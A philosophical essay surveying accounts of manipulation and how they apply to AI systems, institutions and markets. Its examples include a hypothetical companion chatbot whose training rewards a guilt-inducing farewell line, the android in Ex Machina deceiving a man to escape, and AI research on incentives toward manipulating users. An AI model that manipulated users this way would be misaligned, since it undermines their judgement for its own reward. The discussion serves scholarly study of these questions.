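The view also covers some ordinary behaviour. Parents often choose whatever method gets a small child into the bath, because the child can't yet follow the reasons. A cafeteria manager may put the salad first because people tend to take what they see first. Klenk accepts that both are manipulating people, and says that manipulation is often permissible. This makes his broad definition easier to accept, but it also means that being manipulative in his sense isn't enough to make a system objectionable.

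Klenk is more worried that generative AI might be *necessarily* manipulative. A program that produces likely continuations of a text doesn't choose its words to reveal reasons, even when it is explaining how to boil an egg. A definition that counted everything it wrote as manipulative wouldn't help us tell good uses from bad ones. Klenk suggests comparing what a system does with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A chatbot with that aim might give the same instructions for boiling an egg. But when a user was leaving, it might remind her that she had wanted to finish planning her holiday, or just wish her goodnight, and it would be unlikely to say "I'll be alone all night".

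### Definitions from AI research

Around the same time, AI researchers were looking for a definition that didn't require human-like intent, for a more practical reason. They wanted to be able to say that a system was manipulating people without first settling whether it had a mind. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) adapted an idea from research on animal signals, where biologists can call a signal deceptive without attributing beliefs or intentions to the animal that sends it.

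On their definition, a language agent (a system that acts only by producing text) communicates manipulatively if a person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the agent. The response must also have at least one of three causes: her rational deliberation has been bypassed, she has adopted a faulty mental state, or she is under pressure because the agent will make her worse off if she refuses. An agent benefits, roughly, when it does better at what it was trained to do, for instance by earning a higher reward.

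The benefit clause was meant to separate manipulation from error. If a system says something misleading and gains nothing by it, Kenton and colleagues would call that a mistake. But a statement can benefit a system without the benefit explaining why the system made it. Suppose a fault makes a chatbot print the guilt line once during training, the user stays, and the chatbot earns a reward. The user's response benefited the chatbot, so the definition seems to count the line as manipulation, although the benefit came too late to explain why the chatbot printed it. Kenton and colleagues wanted to capture *systematic* manipulation that the agent's objective encourages, and the explanatory condition does this more exactly.

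They also admitted that their definition might be too broad. It could include a sad story, a joke that depends on a momentary false belief, or pictures of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet. They preferred being alerted to too many cases rather than too few. That is reasonable for people testing a system, but less so for anyone deciding what to forbid.

Two years later, Carroll and colleagues described four things that a definition of manipulation might draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They declined to settle on a single definition. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows running from the system's decisions through the things they affect to its reward. In the chatbot's case, one path runs from the farewell to the user's guilt,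 to her staying, to the reward. If the reward is the same whether she stays or leaves, the last arrow is missing and the incentive disappears.

Carroll and colleagues thought that an incentive was neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. It isn't sufficient because a system may never learn to act on the incentive, perhaps for lack of data. It isn't necessary, they argued, because a system with random initial settings could, by an extraordinary fluke, behave in the most manipulative way possible. This argument is convincing if manipulation depends only on what happens to the user. But if the explanatory condition is right, the fluke isn't manipulation, like the cases of the mud and the stranger.

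In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. They saw problems with requiring intent, since nobody agreed on how to measure it, but they also worried about leaving it out. Systems in training often explore by trying things at random. One of them might try something covert and harmful for which it would be rewarded, and this would still seem accidental.

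The selection example suggests that intent isn't needed to deal with this worry. When the chatbot first tries the guilt line, the line's effect on users doesn't yet explain why the chatbot uses it. After ten rounds, that effect explains most of the line's use, even if the chatbot plans nothing and has only acquired a habit. If a more capable system did plan, and came up with a new line because it predicted that users would feel too guilty to leave, that prediction would be part of the explanation, much as Iago's is in his case.

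### Whether this changes the subject

In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation so that it covers machines, instead of treating machines *as if* they manipulated us.

Pepp and her co-authors base their case on what we want the concept of manipulation for, which is to find out who is responsible for manipulation and its harms, and to prevent some of it. If manipulation required intention, we might stop investigating the imaginary Instagram algorithm once we had established that the engineer meant well. On an account that doesn't require intention, the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and we can ask whether the company took enough precautions before releasing it. People can still be responsible on such an account. Pepp and her co-authors place the duty of precaution on the companies, and Carroll and colleagues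 likewise insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

Klenk distinguishes two tests for a definition. The narrow test is whether it captures all cases of manipulation and nothing else. The broad test also considers the effects of using the definition. For example, if an influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, it stops being manipulation once it is exposed. Politicians might conclude that they should teach the public to spot tricks and take no action against the people who use them. Klenk counts this against the definition on the broad test, but leaves open how to weigh such consequences against accuracy.

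Someone who thinks that manipulation requires a motive can reply that Pepp and her co-authors are describing something else. A government can restrict systems that maximise engagement without showing that they manipulate people. And if we extend the word "manipulation" to these systems, we can't assume that whatever was wrong with Iago's behaviour is also wrong with theirs, and would have to argue for that separately.

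This reply is right that usefulness alone doesn't make a definition true. But it assumes that people's existing concept of manipulation clearly requires a motive, and there isn't much evidence either way. Klenk says that empirical research on how people classify influences is still in its infancy. He also points out that a system might persuade its users that its methods were fair when they weren't, so a survey couldn't settle everything.

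At least part of the complaint also seems to carry over. If the user who stayed for the chatbot finds out why it answers goodbyes as it does, she can object that it used the line because the line makes people stay, whether or not they have any reason to. She can object to this whether a designer chose the line or training produced it. If training produced it, she may have nobody to resent, so the complaint isn't the same in every respect. But the shared part is enough to make the wider concept more than a convenient label for regulators.

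On this view, variant A is manipulation because the designer chose the line for its effect on users who were about to leave, and the line makes them feel guilty without giving them a reason to stay. Variant B is manipulation for nearly the same reason, except that training selected the line for that effect. This is true even if everyone at the company took reasonable care. Variant C isn't manipulation, because the fault would have printed the line regardless of its effect on users. Variant D is manipulation for the same reason as B. The operator may be blameworthy for leaving the chatbot running once he knew about the line, but the line was already manipulative before anyone told him.

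## The view that manipulation lies in what happens to the person influenced

In the film *Ex Machina*, an android called Ava pretends to love Caleb, a software engineer, so that he will help her escape from her creator. He does, and she leaves him to die. If manipulation requires a motive, we cannot say that Ava manipulated him without knowing whether she has motives. If it depends on how an influence comes about, we would have to know why she behaves as she does. Klenk discusses the film in his 2022 chapter on injustice and technology, and thinks that we can say what happened to Caleb without knowing either.

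Klenk argues that someone can be manipulated even if nobody and nothing manipulates them. His account is called patient-side because it starts from the "patient", the philosophers' word for whoever is affected. On his definition, a belief, feeling or action is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense, and it is manipulated *because* an injustice explains it. An injustice here is a violation of someone's rights or entitlements, and it may be trivial.

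### Othello with and without Iago

Klenk supports the definition by varying Shakespeare's story. In the original, Iago cares only that his plan works, not whether Othello has any reason to believe what Iago wants him to believe. Klenk counts this as a violation of what Othello is entitled to, and this violation explains why Othello believes that Desdemona has been unfaithful. In the variation, Desdemona really has been unfaithful, so Othello's belief is true, but he could still complain about how he came by it.

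Now suppose that Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Klenk thinks whatever was wrong with Othello's belief is still wrong with it, so Iago's inner nature can't matter. Finally, suppose that Iago is honest, and Othello comes to believe the same thing because he has a bad dream or is going mad. This is just as tragic, but it would be odd to say that Othello was manipulated. Klenk concludes that manipulated behaviour requires an injustice.

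The variations support a weaker conclusion than this. The bad dream removes the injustice, but it also removes the schemer and anything else that was there because of its effect on Othello. Those who think manipulation requires a motive and those who accept the explanatory condition can therefore explain the case equally well. The cyborg case doesn't settle the matter either, because most readers will imagine him plotting just as the human Iago did. Klenk needs a case in which an injustice shapes what someone thinks or wants although nobody planned it, and he finds one in work on oppression.

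### Preferences formed under oppression

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides he doesn't want them. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, roughly one that a person forms because of what they can't have. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), David Enoch compares the fox with a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. She may endorse this preference without any inner conflict. The content of the preference isn't what makes it suspect, since another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of her.

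Enoch thinks the difference lies in the preference's history. The first woman's preference was shaped by a social order that routinely violates her rights, so it is less than fully autonomous. When she acts on it, she isn't fully the author of her own life. Nobody wronged the fox, so his preference doesn't have this defect. It would if the grapes had been rightfully his and Aesop had put them out of reach because he needed a story.

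Klenk adopts this criterion and argues that Enoch has really described manipulated behaviour. One of his examples is Vasanti, a woman from Martha Nussbaum's work on women in India. After years in an abusive marriage, she thought abuse was a normal part of a woman's life. On Klenk's account, her belief is manipulated whether or not anyone set out to make her think so.

Enoch doesn't go this far. He says it isn't clear in what sense deeply oppressed people are *necessarily* coerced or manipulated, and on that basis argues against explaining their lack of autonomy by a list of such influences. Klenk answers that there is no principled reason to explain problematic preferences differently from other problematic mental states. He may be right, but a shared explanation need not be called manipulation. We could also say that Vasanti was wronged, and that the wrong distorted what she expected from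 life. Still, in her case, unlike in the Othello variations, the injustice plainly matters and there may be no schemer.

### The captive who learns to love the piano

Not every injustice that helps shape a preference counts against it. Enoch imagines a kidnapper who locks someone up for years in a room with little besides a piano. The captive comes to love playing and continues after her release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice, and without it she might never have touched a piano, yet her love of playing seems to be fully her own.

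Enoch says an injustice counts only if it is against the person herself and her preference is sensitive to the circumstances *being* unjust. He admits this isn't fully precise. Klenk asks instead whether the preference would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. If a snowstorm had trapped the same woman in a cabin with a piano for long enough, she would probably have come to love playing there too. So the kidnapping doesn't explain her preference in the relevant sense.

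This test may also imply that Othello wasn't manipulated, since he might have reached the same belief if the handkerchief had turned up by accident. Both the cabin and the accident remove the wrong but keep the object involved, whether the piano or the handkerchief. Klenk would need a reason to count the cabin as a similar circumstance but not the accident, and he leaves the full conditions for a relevant explanation to a wider discussion.

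A better test might be whether the feature that makes the treatment unjust also produces the result. Iago wrongs Othello by feeding him misleading evidence, and that evidence produces the belief. The kidnapper wrongs the captive by taking away her freedom, but the piano won her over. The test also seems to give the right answer for the woman who goes hungry. Her society wrongs her by treating her needs as less important than her husband's, and she has learned to think of them that way.

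### Injustice without a present culprit

Klenk uses Miranda Fricker's notion of hermeneutical injustice to argue that an injustice can exist without anyone currently committing it. As he describes it, this kind of injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared understanding leaves members of some group unable to make sense of their own experiences. In the 1970s, for example, women who were sexually harassed often couldn't communicate what was happening to them, partly because they had little social power. One of them might have concluded that she was being oversensitive. People may have helped create the gap, but we don't need to find them to explain her belief.

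*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives a similar medical example. A patient has come to believe, from novels, films, school lessons and her parents, that only productive lives are valuable. She agrees to risky surgery because her illness would end the only work she considers productive. We might feel that her consent isn't completely effective, but it would be hard to name a person responsible.

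To connect such injustices with technology, Klenk appeals to affordances, which are the ways a thing makes some thoughts and actions more likely for a particular kind of user. A chair makes people more likely to sit down, though it has no intentions. A recommender system may likewise make its users more likely to believe falsehoods. If they are entitled to the truth, the system contributes to a violation of that entitlement, and the violation may explain why some of them believe that the 2020 US election was rigged. Those users are then manipulated even if the system has no intentions, though Klenk grants that this may leave a responsibility gap.

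The argument relies heavily on an entitlement to truth, which Klenk only supposes. If this entitlement were violated whenever something led a person to a false belief, a misprinted train timetable would manipulate passengers. Fricker's example shows that an injustice can outlast the people who caused it, but that injustice still lies in how a society treats some of its members, so the example doesn't support such a broad entitlement.

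### Low underpasses and a feint at chess

Klenk also discusses an example from Langdon Winner, in which a city's underpasses are so low that they keep some groups of people from reaching places such as the beach. All citizens are entitled to use a public beach, so the underpasses are unjust to these people, and the injustice explains why they don't go. Klenk's definition therefore implies that the city's architecture manipulates them, and he accepts this.

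This is hard to believe. A family whose bus can't get through the underpass may know what is stopping them and want to go to the beach as much as ever. The underpass has shut them out, as a locked gate would. The account has the same difficulty with a robber who threatens to shoot. His victim hands over her wallet because of an injustice, since the feature that makes the threat unjust also makes it work. The account therefore seems to count the threat as manipulation, but Klenk himself treats coercion as a different form of influence.

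He could add that the injustice must change what the person believes, feels or wants. That would exclude the family, though not the victim of the robbery, who acts out of fear. The underpasses could still manipulate people eventually. If their grandchildren came to think that the beach was dull and that they wouldn't enjoy it anyway, their preference would resemble the fox's after Aesop had taken his grapes, and it would be more natural to call it manipulated.

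A chess case that Klenk credits to Nathan Wildman raises the opposite problem. Iago makes a series of moves so that Othello will expect an attack on one side of the board, then attacks on the other. This looks like manipulation, but Iago has done nothing wrong. Klenk replies that Othello was perhaps fooled or duped but not manipulated, because Iago kept to the rules and no norm of chess requires players to care whether their opponents see the real reasons for their moves.

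The reply is plausible for feints, which every player expects. But suppose that Iago plays a strong move, then groans and puts his head in his hands, so that Othello takes the move for a blunder. The rules don't mention groaning. Whether people say that Othello was entitled to fairer treatment will depend on whether they think this is manipulation or part of the game. They seem to decide first whether he was manipulated, and then what he was entitled to.

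### Whether the account assumes the wrong it should explain

This would be a serious problem, because we are supposed to use the injustice to identify who has been manipulated. Klenk is confident that we will find some injustice wherever we are prepared to speak of manipulated behaviour. But he says that if flirting results in manipulated behaviour, this is because it involves manipulative behaviour, which is an injustice. Here we have to recognise the manipulation before we can find the injustice. Enoch warns against a similar circle in his own account. The injustice that makes a preference less autonomous can't just be that same assault on the person's autonomy.

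Klenk can avoid the circle when there is a manipulator, because the injustice can then be the manipulator's indifference to reasons. He can't say this when there is no manipulator, which is where a patient-side account was supposed to help. In those cases he needs entitlements that we would recognise without already thinking of manipulation, such as the right to use a public beach. Caleb's supposed right to be "shielded from seduction" is less convincing, since few people would have called it a right before seeing the film.

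Enoch admits that if an expansive theory of justice entitles people to a long list of things, many of our preferences will be less than fully autonomous. He finds this sad but not implausible, and adds that autonomy is a matter of degree. Klenk's definition, however, doesn't mention degrees. If most of what people want turned out to be manipulated, the word "manipulated" would no longer help us pick out cases like Othello's.

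Klenk also argues from how people classify cases. In an unpublished experiment, he and two colleagues showed participants short descriptions of clear cases such as Othello's and asked whether the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. The participants agreed that the cases were manipulation but disagreed about which of these conditions accounted for it. If manipulation consisted in one of the four, Klenk says, many people would be wrong about what manipulation is, which would be surprising in a species that evolved to detect cheats. Injustice would explain their agreement, since every case plausibly involved an injustice.

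But people can reliably recognise something and still be wrong about what makes it what it is, as most of us are about the grammar of our own language. If injustice is the right answer, the participants who chose "deceived" were also wrong about the underlying condition, unless we reinterpret their answer.

The account explains why people can complain of manipulation that left them better off, since they were wronged even if the result was good. But Klenk can't then use the fact that someone was manipulated to explain why they were wronged. Allen Wood's worry about definitions that build in condemnation also applies here.

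### Comparing people with their better-informed selves

An account can start from the person influenced without relying on a theory of justice. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Christian Tarsney (2024) proposes a test for statements produced by AI systems. The test compares what a statement leads someone to believe or choose with what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal if she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the matter is.

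A system's statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse, under those conditions, for someone in her actual situation. Neither definition depends on the system's goals or on whether its influence is hidden.

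Tarsney wants semi-ideal conditions to be ones we could roughly create, so that we could find out what people actually conclude in them. He doesn't assume that people in these conditions reason well. If the test instead depended on what people *ought* to believe or choose, someone would have to decide that for them, and a system might then conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reached the approved view.

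He mentions a car manufacturer that advertises a safety award but not the award that a more credible organisation gave to a competitor. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer, "This car won an award for safety", and also leaves out the competitor's award. She had thought it 50% likely that this car was the safer of the two, and now she thinks it 70% likely. If she had seen all the published results and had time to consider them, she would have settled on 30%. The statement therefore moved her belief from 20 percentage points away from that figure to 40. If customers tend to react as she does, the statement is deceptive, although it is true.

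The statement is also manipulative if it tends to make customers buy this car instead of the competitor's, and they would regard this car as the worse choice under semi-ideal conditions. If they still buy the competitor's car because it is cheaper, the statement is deceptive but not manipulative. A statement can be deceptive even when it pushes someone in the right direction. If the customer would have settled on 55%, moving her from 50% to 70% leaves her 15 points away instead of 5.

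The test has the advantage that we can at least imagine running it. Evaluators could compare what people choose without the system, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse once they are well informed. Tarsney thinks doing this by hand for every system would take far too much work, so he suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context.

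But the test misses manipulation that leads to a good choice. Suppose a fitness app shames a user into going for a run that she would endorse if she were well informed and had time to think. The test does not count the shaming as manipulative. Klenk rejects accounts of this general kind because a nudge that stops him from booking a transatlantic flight may serve his aim of living carbon-neutral and still be manipulative. Tarsney would probably accept the result, since he thinks the outcome of influence matters, rather than the process that produces it.

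Oppression also limits the test. Some of the women in Nussbaum's examples were severely malnourished but didn't think they were until a government programme raised their awareness, so their problem may have been a lack of information. But a woman who thinks that her husband's hunger matters more than hers might know everything about nutrition and still endorse going without. A chatbot that praised her sacrifice would then pass Tarsney's test, even if her preference is a clear case of manipulated behaviour on Klenk's account.

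### Manipulation and honest error

Suppose an assistant has out-of-date information and tells a user that the nearest pharmacy is open until ten. She walks there and finds it closed. If she had seen the current opening hours, she would have gone to a different pharmacy. On Tarsney's definitions, the statement was deceptive about the opening hours and manipulative about where to go, though most people would call it a mistake.

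This is partly deliberate. Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI than for people, and he is willing to count some AI behaviour as manipulative even if we wouldn't call it that in a human. A system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He also notes that a language model can make up a slander about a real person without anyone intending to deceive.

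Yet elsewhere in the same paper, Tarsney treats made-up facts and manipulation as different problems. He expects made-up facts to become less common as systems become more capable, and manipulation to become more serious, other things being equal. His test can't be used to distinguish the two, because it depends only on where people end up. The distinction matters in practice because new data would fix the pharmacy listing but not a system that had learned to send people wherever it earned a commission.

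Other definitions exclude errors by requiring a purpose. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), manipulation involves *deliberately* circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often describe it as influencing someone, without their full awareness or understanding, *in order to* achieve a goal. The pharmacy listing doesn't fit the last two descriptions, and producing it wouldn't show that the assistant was capable of deception in Dung's sense. But applying these definitions requires deciding what a system's goals are or what it does deliberately, which Tarsney wanted to avoid.

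The explanatory condition could separate the two cases without referring to goals, but only if it depends on something beyond the user, namely why the system says what it says. Klenk's account also depends on something beyond the user, the injustice. If people are entitled only to reasonable care and not to the truth, a careful mistake does them no injustice, and someone who acts on it isn't manipulated.

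Tarsney's test gives the same result for all four variants of the chatbot that answers "goodbye", since the user reads the same words and does the same thing in each. If users who knew that the program doesn't sit alone all night, and who had a moment to think, would generally prefer to leave, then the reply is manipulative even in C, where it is only a fault. On Klenk's account, the user in A is manipulated because the designer didn't care whether she had any reason to stay. She is probably also manipulated in B and D, if it is an injustice to give people a companion that makes them feel guilty for leaving, whether or not anyone knows that it does. C is closer to Othello's bad dream, unless she is entitled to protection even from random faults.

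## The view that institutions and markets can manipulate

Allen Wood argued in a 2014 essay that there can be "manipulation without a manipulator". His examples were the institution of advertising and the free market, which influence what people want and buy although neither is a person. Structural accounts like his locate manipulation in institutions, incentives or markets rather than in individual dealings between agents.

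Like Klenk, Wood starts with the person influenced, and he holds that manipulation circumvents or subverts her rational decision-making. Similarly, he holds that a person is coerced when she does something because she has no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is subtler, since it leaves the alternatives in place but makes some of them less attractive. Neither definition mentions a coercer or manipulator. Harrison (2015), in *Manipulation*, a review of the book containing Wood's essay, sees some sense in this, since a fallen tree pins a man to the ground whether the wind blew it over or an enemy pushed it.

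But nobody would say that the wind coerced him. Baron, who also has an essay in the book, thinks it is more natural to speak of force when there is no coercer. Harrison adds that a barking dog and a person making threats may both make someone cross the road, but only the threats take away some of her dignity and give her reason to think she has been wronged.

Baron similarly replies that advertisers manipulate people but advertising itself doesn't, because "advertising" is just a name for what many agencies, clients and broadcasters do. If some of it is manipulative, one of them must have had an aim and taken too little care over how to achieve it.

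### How an institution keeps what works

This reply works well when such a person exists, but less well for the subscription service whose three teams, each for a respectable reason, made its cancellation page confusing. Suppose the company also has a rule to reverse any website change after which more customers leave, and to keep the rest. A manager who has since retired introduced the rule, with reasonable care, to catch broken links. After two years of small changes, the page is a maze. It is that way because it stops people from cancelling, but perhaps nobody at the company ever had that aim or was reckless about it.

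Here an institution meets the explanatory condition, since its practices persist partly because of how they influence people's choices. Baron can say that the company's employees should have looked at the page. Perhaps they should have, but by then we have already decided that the page is manipulative and are looking for someone to blame.

Competition can push businesses to manipulate their customers. Suppose two websites sell tickets to the same concert for €50. One shows the full price from the start. The other advertises €40 and adds a €10 fee on the last page, when many customers have already chosen their seats and don't want to start again. If the second website takes most of the customers, the first has to copy it or close. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that in competitive markets, if people have a weakness that can be exploited for profit,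 someone will generally exploit it sooner or later.

The ticket case supports Wood less than it seems to, though. Each seller who adds a late fee wants customers to pay it and doesn't much care how they come to agree, so Baron can say that the sellers manipulate and that the market only puts them under pressure to do so. That pressure explains why customers everywhere meet the same trick, but it doesn't follow that the market itself manipulates them.

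### Benn and Lazar on two kinds of criticism

A structural objection to manipulation doesn't have to treat the structure as the manipulator. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with messages, products or content meant to shape their behaviour.

Interactional criticism evaluates dealings between agents by whether they violate anyone's "self-authenticating" claims, which are enough by themselves to give other people a duty. Slaves, for example, had a claim to freedom regardless of how many people supported abolition. Structural criticism evaluates the social structures that emerge from all these dealings, including how they distribute power, knowledge and resources. Benn and Lazar think that individuals have no self-authenticating claim to one such distribution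 over another, so a political community has to decide together which it wants.

They define social structures as the intended or unintended products of interaction among people that "reliably program for" certain outcomes. The idea of programming comes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, one particular molecule breaks the glass, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. The ticket market is like the temperature, because if one seller refuses to add late fees, another will.

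Benn and Lazar hold that it is manipulation to undermine someone's decision-making power in order to change her behaviour, for example by preying on her emotions or mental shortcuts. The manipulation needn't be hidden. They think it is wrong both because it subordinates her will and because the manipulator treats her as an inferior.

The interactional objection is that companies manipulate each of us online. Benn and Lazar find some truth in this, since a company may tailor its message to the kind of persuasion that works best on a particular person, who would probably resist if she knew. More often it only selects which product to show her, which is ordinary market research with better data. They think manipulation is more serious the more likely it is to succeed and the worse the resulting choice is for the person. On the evidence they cite, targeted advertising has little effect on any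 one person, and usually only her choice of product is at stake. Even in politics, a single vote almost never decides anything. They make an exception for people whose whole view of the world has changed because of advertisements and recommender systems.

The finding about advertisements may not apply to chatbots, because people only glance at an advertisement, while a companion chatbot can talk to the same person every night for a year and adjust to her answers. If the chatbot's influence is much stronger as a result, the interactional objection is much stronger too.

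Benn and Lazar think the structural objection is more serious. They call an intervention *stochastic* manipulation when it is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but makes a real difference to what a group does.

### Two hundred thousand choices

A shopping site has 40 million users, and each of them decides once whether to buy insurance for a parcel. The insurance is worthless, because the site refunds lost parcels anyway. At first 10% buy it. Then the site adds the words "Thousands of parcels go missing every day", and the figure rises to 10.5%, which means the added sentence has altered 200,000 choices.

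No customer can show that the warning caused her purchase. Of the 4.2 million people who now buy the insurance, 4 million would have bought it without the warning. If the warning put nobody off, the chance that it made the difference for any given buyer is 200,000 in 4.2 million, or about 1 in 21. She may remember reading it, but that doesn't show it changed her decision, because people who would have bought the insurance anyway remember it too.

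Outsiders would find it hard to detect even the total effect. A researcher who recruited 1,000 people to see each version of the page would learn very little, since chance would often produce a difference of more than a percentage point. The site can show each version to a million people and measure the effect quite precisely. Benn and Lazar also object to this imbalance. They compare it to a situation where only a private company can test the water for contamination, and the company won't publish the results.

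The size of the effect doesn't show that the sentence is manipulative. If the site had written "We refund lost parcels anyway", perhaps 200,000 people would have decided against the insurance, and none of them could have proved that the sentence changed their decision either. But that sentence would have given them a good reason to decline. To tell the two sentences apart, we still have to ask how each one influences its readers.

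Two hundred thousand particular people in the example paid for something useless because of a misleading hint, so the example also doesn't show that the site manipulated a group without manipulating any individuals. These people can't prove that the hint was the reason they paid, which is a problem for a court, but that doesn't mean they have no grounds for complaint.

Benn and Lazar do think that individual complaints are weaker in such cases. Imagine a salesman with two pitches. The first nearly always works, and he uses it successfully on Ben. The second works on about one customer in a hundred. He tries it on Clara and 99 others, and it works only on Clara. If he wrongs Clara as seriously as he wrongs Ben, and if failed attempts are almost as wrong as successful ones, then he wrongs each of the other 99 almost as seriously as he wrongs Ben. Benn and Lazar find this implausible. They conclude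 that using the less reliable pitch shows less disrespect, so Clara's complaint is weaker than Ben's.

The weak point seems to be the premise about failed attempts. Clara bought something because of the pitch, and the 99 didn't. Benn and Lazar themselves say that the effect on her autonomy is as great as if the pitch had been certain to work, so we could attribute the difference between her and the 99 to that effect and still hold that her complaint is as serious as Ben's. It is also odd to call the site's sentence a long shot, because although it had little chance of working on any one customer, the site could be practically certain that it would work on about 200,000 of them.

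### Power over a whole population

The structural objection doesn't depend on that argument. Two hundred thousand votes can decide an election, and then everyone has to live with the result, including people whose votes nobody influenced. Benn and Lazar are most worried that a few people can have so much power over a population.

They also think that stochastic manipulation makes people less willing to deliberate together, even when it doesn't work. They compare this to suspecting that some of your fellow citizens are Cylons, the human-looking robots in *Battlestar Galactica* that a central controller can reprogram. You would have little reason to argue with your neighbour about taxes if you thought she might be one. People tend to believe that online influence works on others but not on themselves, so this suspicion can spread even if the influence is weak.

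According to Benn and Lazar, the worst manipulation online is of a more traditional kind, done by people who lie to users and exploit their fears. Recommender systems lead users to these manipulators because the systems select whatever keeps users engaged, and manipulators produce very engaging material. A platform could correct this by promoting what is good for its users to know, but then it would have even more power over them.

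These are convincing reasons to look beyond single users. They don't support Wood, however, because stochastic manipulation still has manipulators, the people or organizations who use the tools. "Structural" here describes the objection, not the manipulator. Benn and Lazar also stretch the word "manipulation" at times. One example is the badge that encourages people to buy products with Amazon Prime. Each purchase may benefit the buyer, but together the purchases drive Amazon's competitors out of business. Benn and Lazar regard this as preying on people's failure to coordinate. But a buyer who gets her kettle sooner and cheaper may have chosen sensibly, and the objection to the overall result seems to be about monopoly.

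### Unjust structures and rising prices

Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice may seem to give Wood better support. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Sandy can't afford a flat near her job, so she spends her savings on a car. When she finds a flat she can afford, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. She and her children may become homeless. Everyone she deals with follows the normal rules, and some are kind to her. Young thinks Sandy still suffers an injustice, because the combined effect of many people acting within accepted rules is to put a whole class of people at risk of losing their homes.

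If Young is right that a structure can be unjust without any individual wrongdoer, it would be strange to insist that manipulation could never be like that. But the housing market doesn't manipulate Sandy, even on Wood's account, because it takes away her options without affecting her judgement. She understands her situation and reasons about it well.

Markets also influence judgement more directly. *Living with the Invisible Hand* (Hussain, Ripstein and Vrousalis, 2023) describes markets as systems of governance that need justifying as states do, although their authority is impersonal. According to *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (Franklin-Hall, 2025), Waheed Hussain objects that the market draws us into patterns of activity that bypass our judgement as rational beings. Friedrich Hayek's example of tin illustrates such a pattern. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers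 all over the world use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know why, and nobody asks them whether the new pattern is a good one.

A higher price gives a manufacturer a good reason to use less tin. The market bypasses her judgement about the whole pattern, which sounds like manipulation, but it doesn't bypass her judgement about what to do. Hodgson (2025), in *Patterns, Prices, and Powers*, thinks that Hussain would do better to stress the need to justify particular market institutions than their "judgment-bypassing" character. That seems right, and it also counts against saying that the free market *as such* manipulates people, since late fees subvert customers' decisions in a way that the price of tin doesn't.

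### Whether a structure can gaslight

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about gaslighting. The word comes from a play, later a film, in which a husband secretly causes the lamps to dim and tells his wife that she is imagining it. Some now speak of *structural* gaslighting, a term Nora Berenstain uses for conceptual work that hides the connections between oppressive structures and the harm they regularly do. An example might be a theory that attributes a minority's poor health entirely to diet and never mentions where its members are allowed to live.

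Kate Abramson disagrees in *On Gaslighting* (2024). She thinks that people gaslight one another, but that social structures such as sexism and racism don't gaslight anyone. In her account, a gaslighter tries, perhaps without realising it, to make someone feel that her reactions and perceptions have no basis at all, so that she can no longer stand up to him. Sexism and racism supply many ideas that gaslighters can use, such as the old idea that women are hysterical.

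She seems to be right about Berenstain's use of the word. A theory can hide the causes of a harm without making anyone doubt their own mind, and the people it describes may think it is obviously false. Hiding those causes is bad, but it differs from what happens to the wife in the film.

A harder case is a woman with chest pains who sees five doctors. All of them honestly follow a guideline based on studies of men and tell her that she is only anxious, and she stops trusting her own sense of what is happening in her body. Like the women in Fricker's example of hermeneutical injustice, she doubts herself because of a gap in what her society understands. Abramson can say that nobody gaslit her, since nobody was trying to make her doubt herself. The guideline doesn't manipulate her either if it persists only because no one has done better studies. But suppose an insurer's review procedure had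 kept the guideline because patients who doubt themselves make fewer claims. The guideline would then persist partly *because* it undermines their confidence, and it could be called manipulative even if this wasn't gaslighting. So even if Abramson is right about gaslighting, manipulation in general might still be structural.

### Manipulation and harmful social influence

Manipulation must be narrower than harmful social influence, or the term would add nothing. Oil companies, for example, spent decades selling petrol containing lead, which damages children's brains and can make people more impulsive. An industry thus had a widespread and harmful influence on how people decide. But the companies added lead to stop engines knocking, and would have done so even if it had no effect on the brain, so it would be wrong to say that they manipulated people with it.

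The late fee differs from leaded exhaust because it persists on account of its effect on customers' decisions, and this changes the remedy. Once the companies took the lead out, they had no reason to look for something else that would damage children's brains. But if a regulator bans late fees and sellers still profit from customers' reluctance to start again, sellers will probably find another way to use that reluctance, such as a countdown clock. Calling this influence "manipulation", rather than only "harmful social influence", makes it clear that stopping it usually requires changing what gets rewarded.

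The two expressions also differ in the other direction, because manipulation can leave people better off, as it did the woman whose friend manipulated her into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner.

Calling institutions or markets manipulative is informative when the term describes particular practices that get round or distort people's judgement and persist because they do. It is much less informative when applied to "advertising" or "the free market" as a whole, since markets also keep good bakeries in business because people like their bread.

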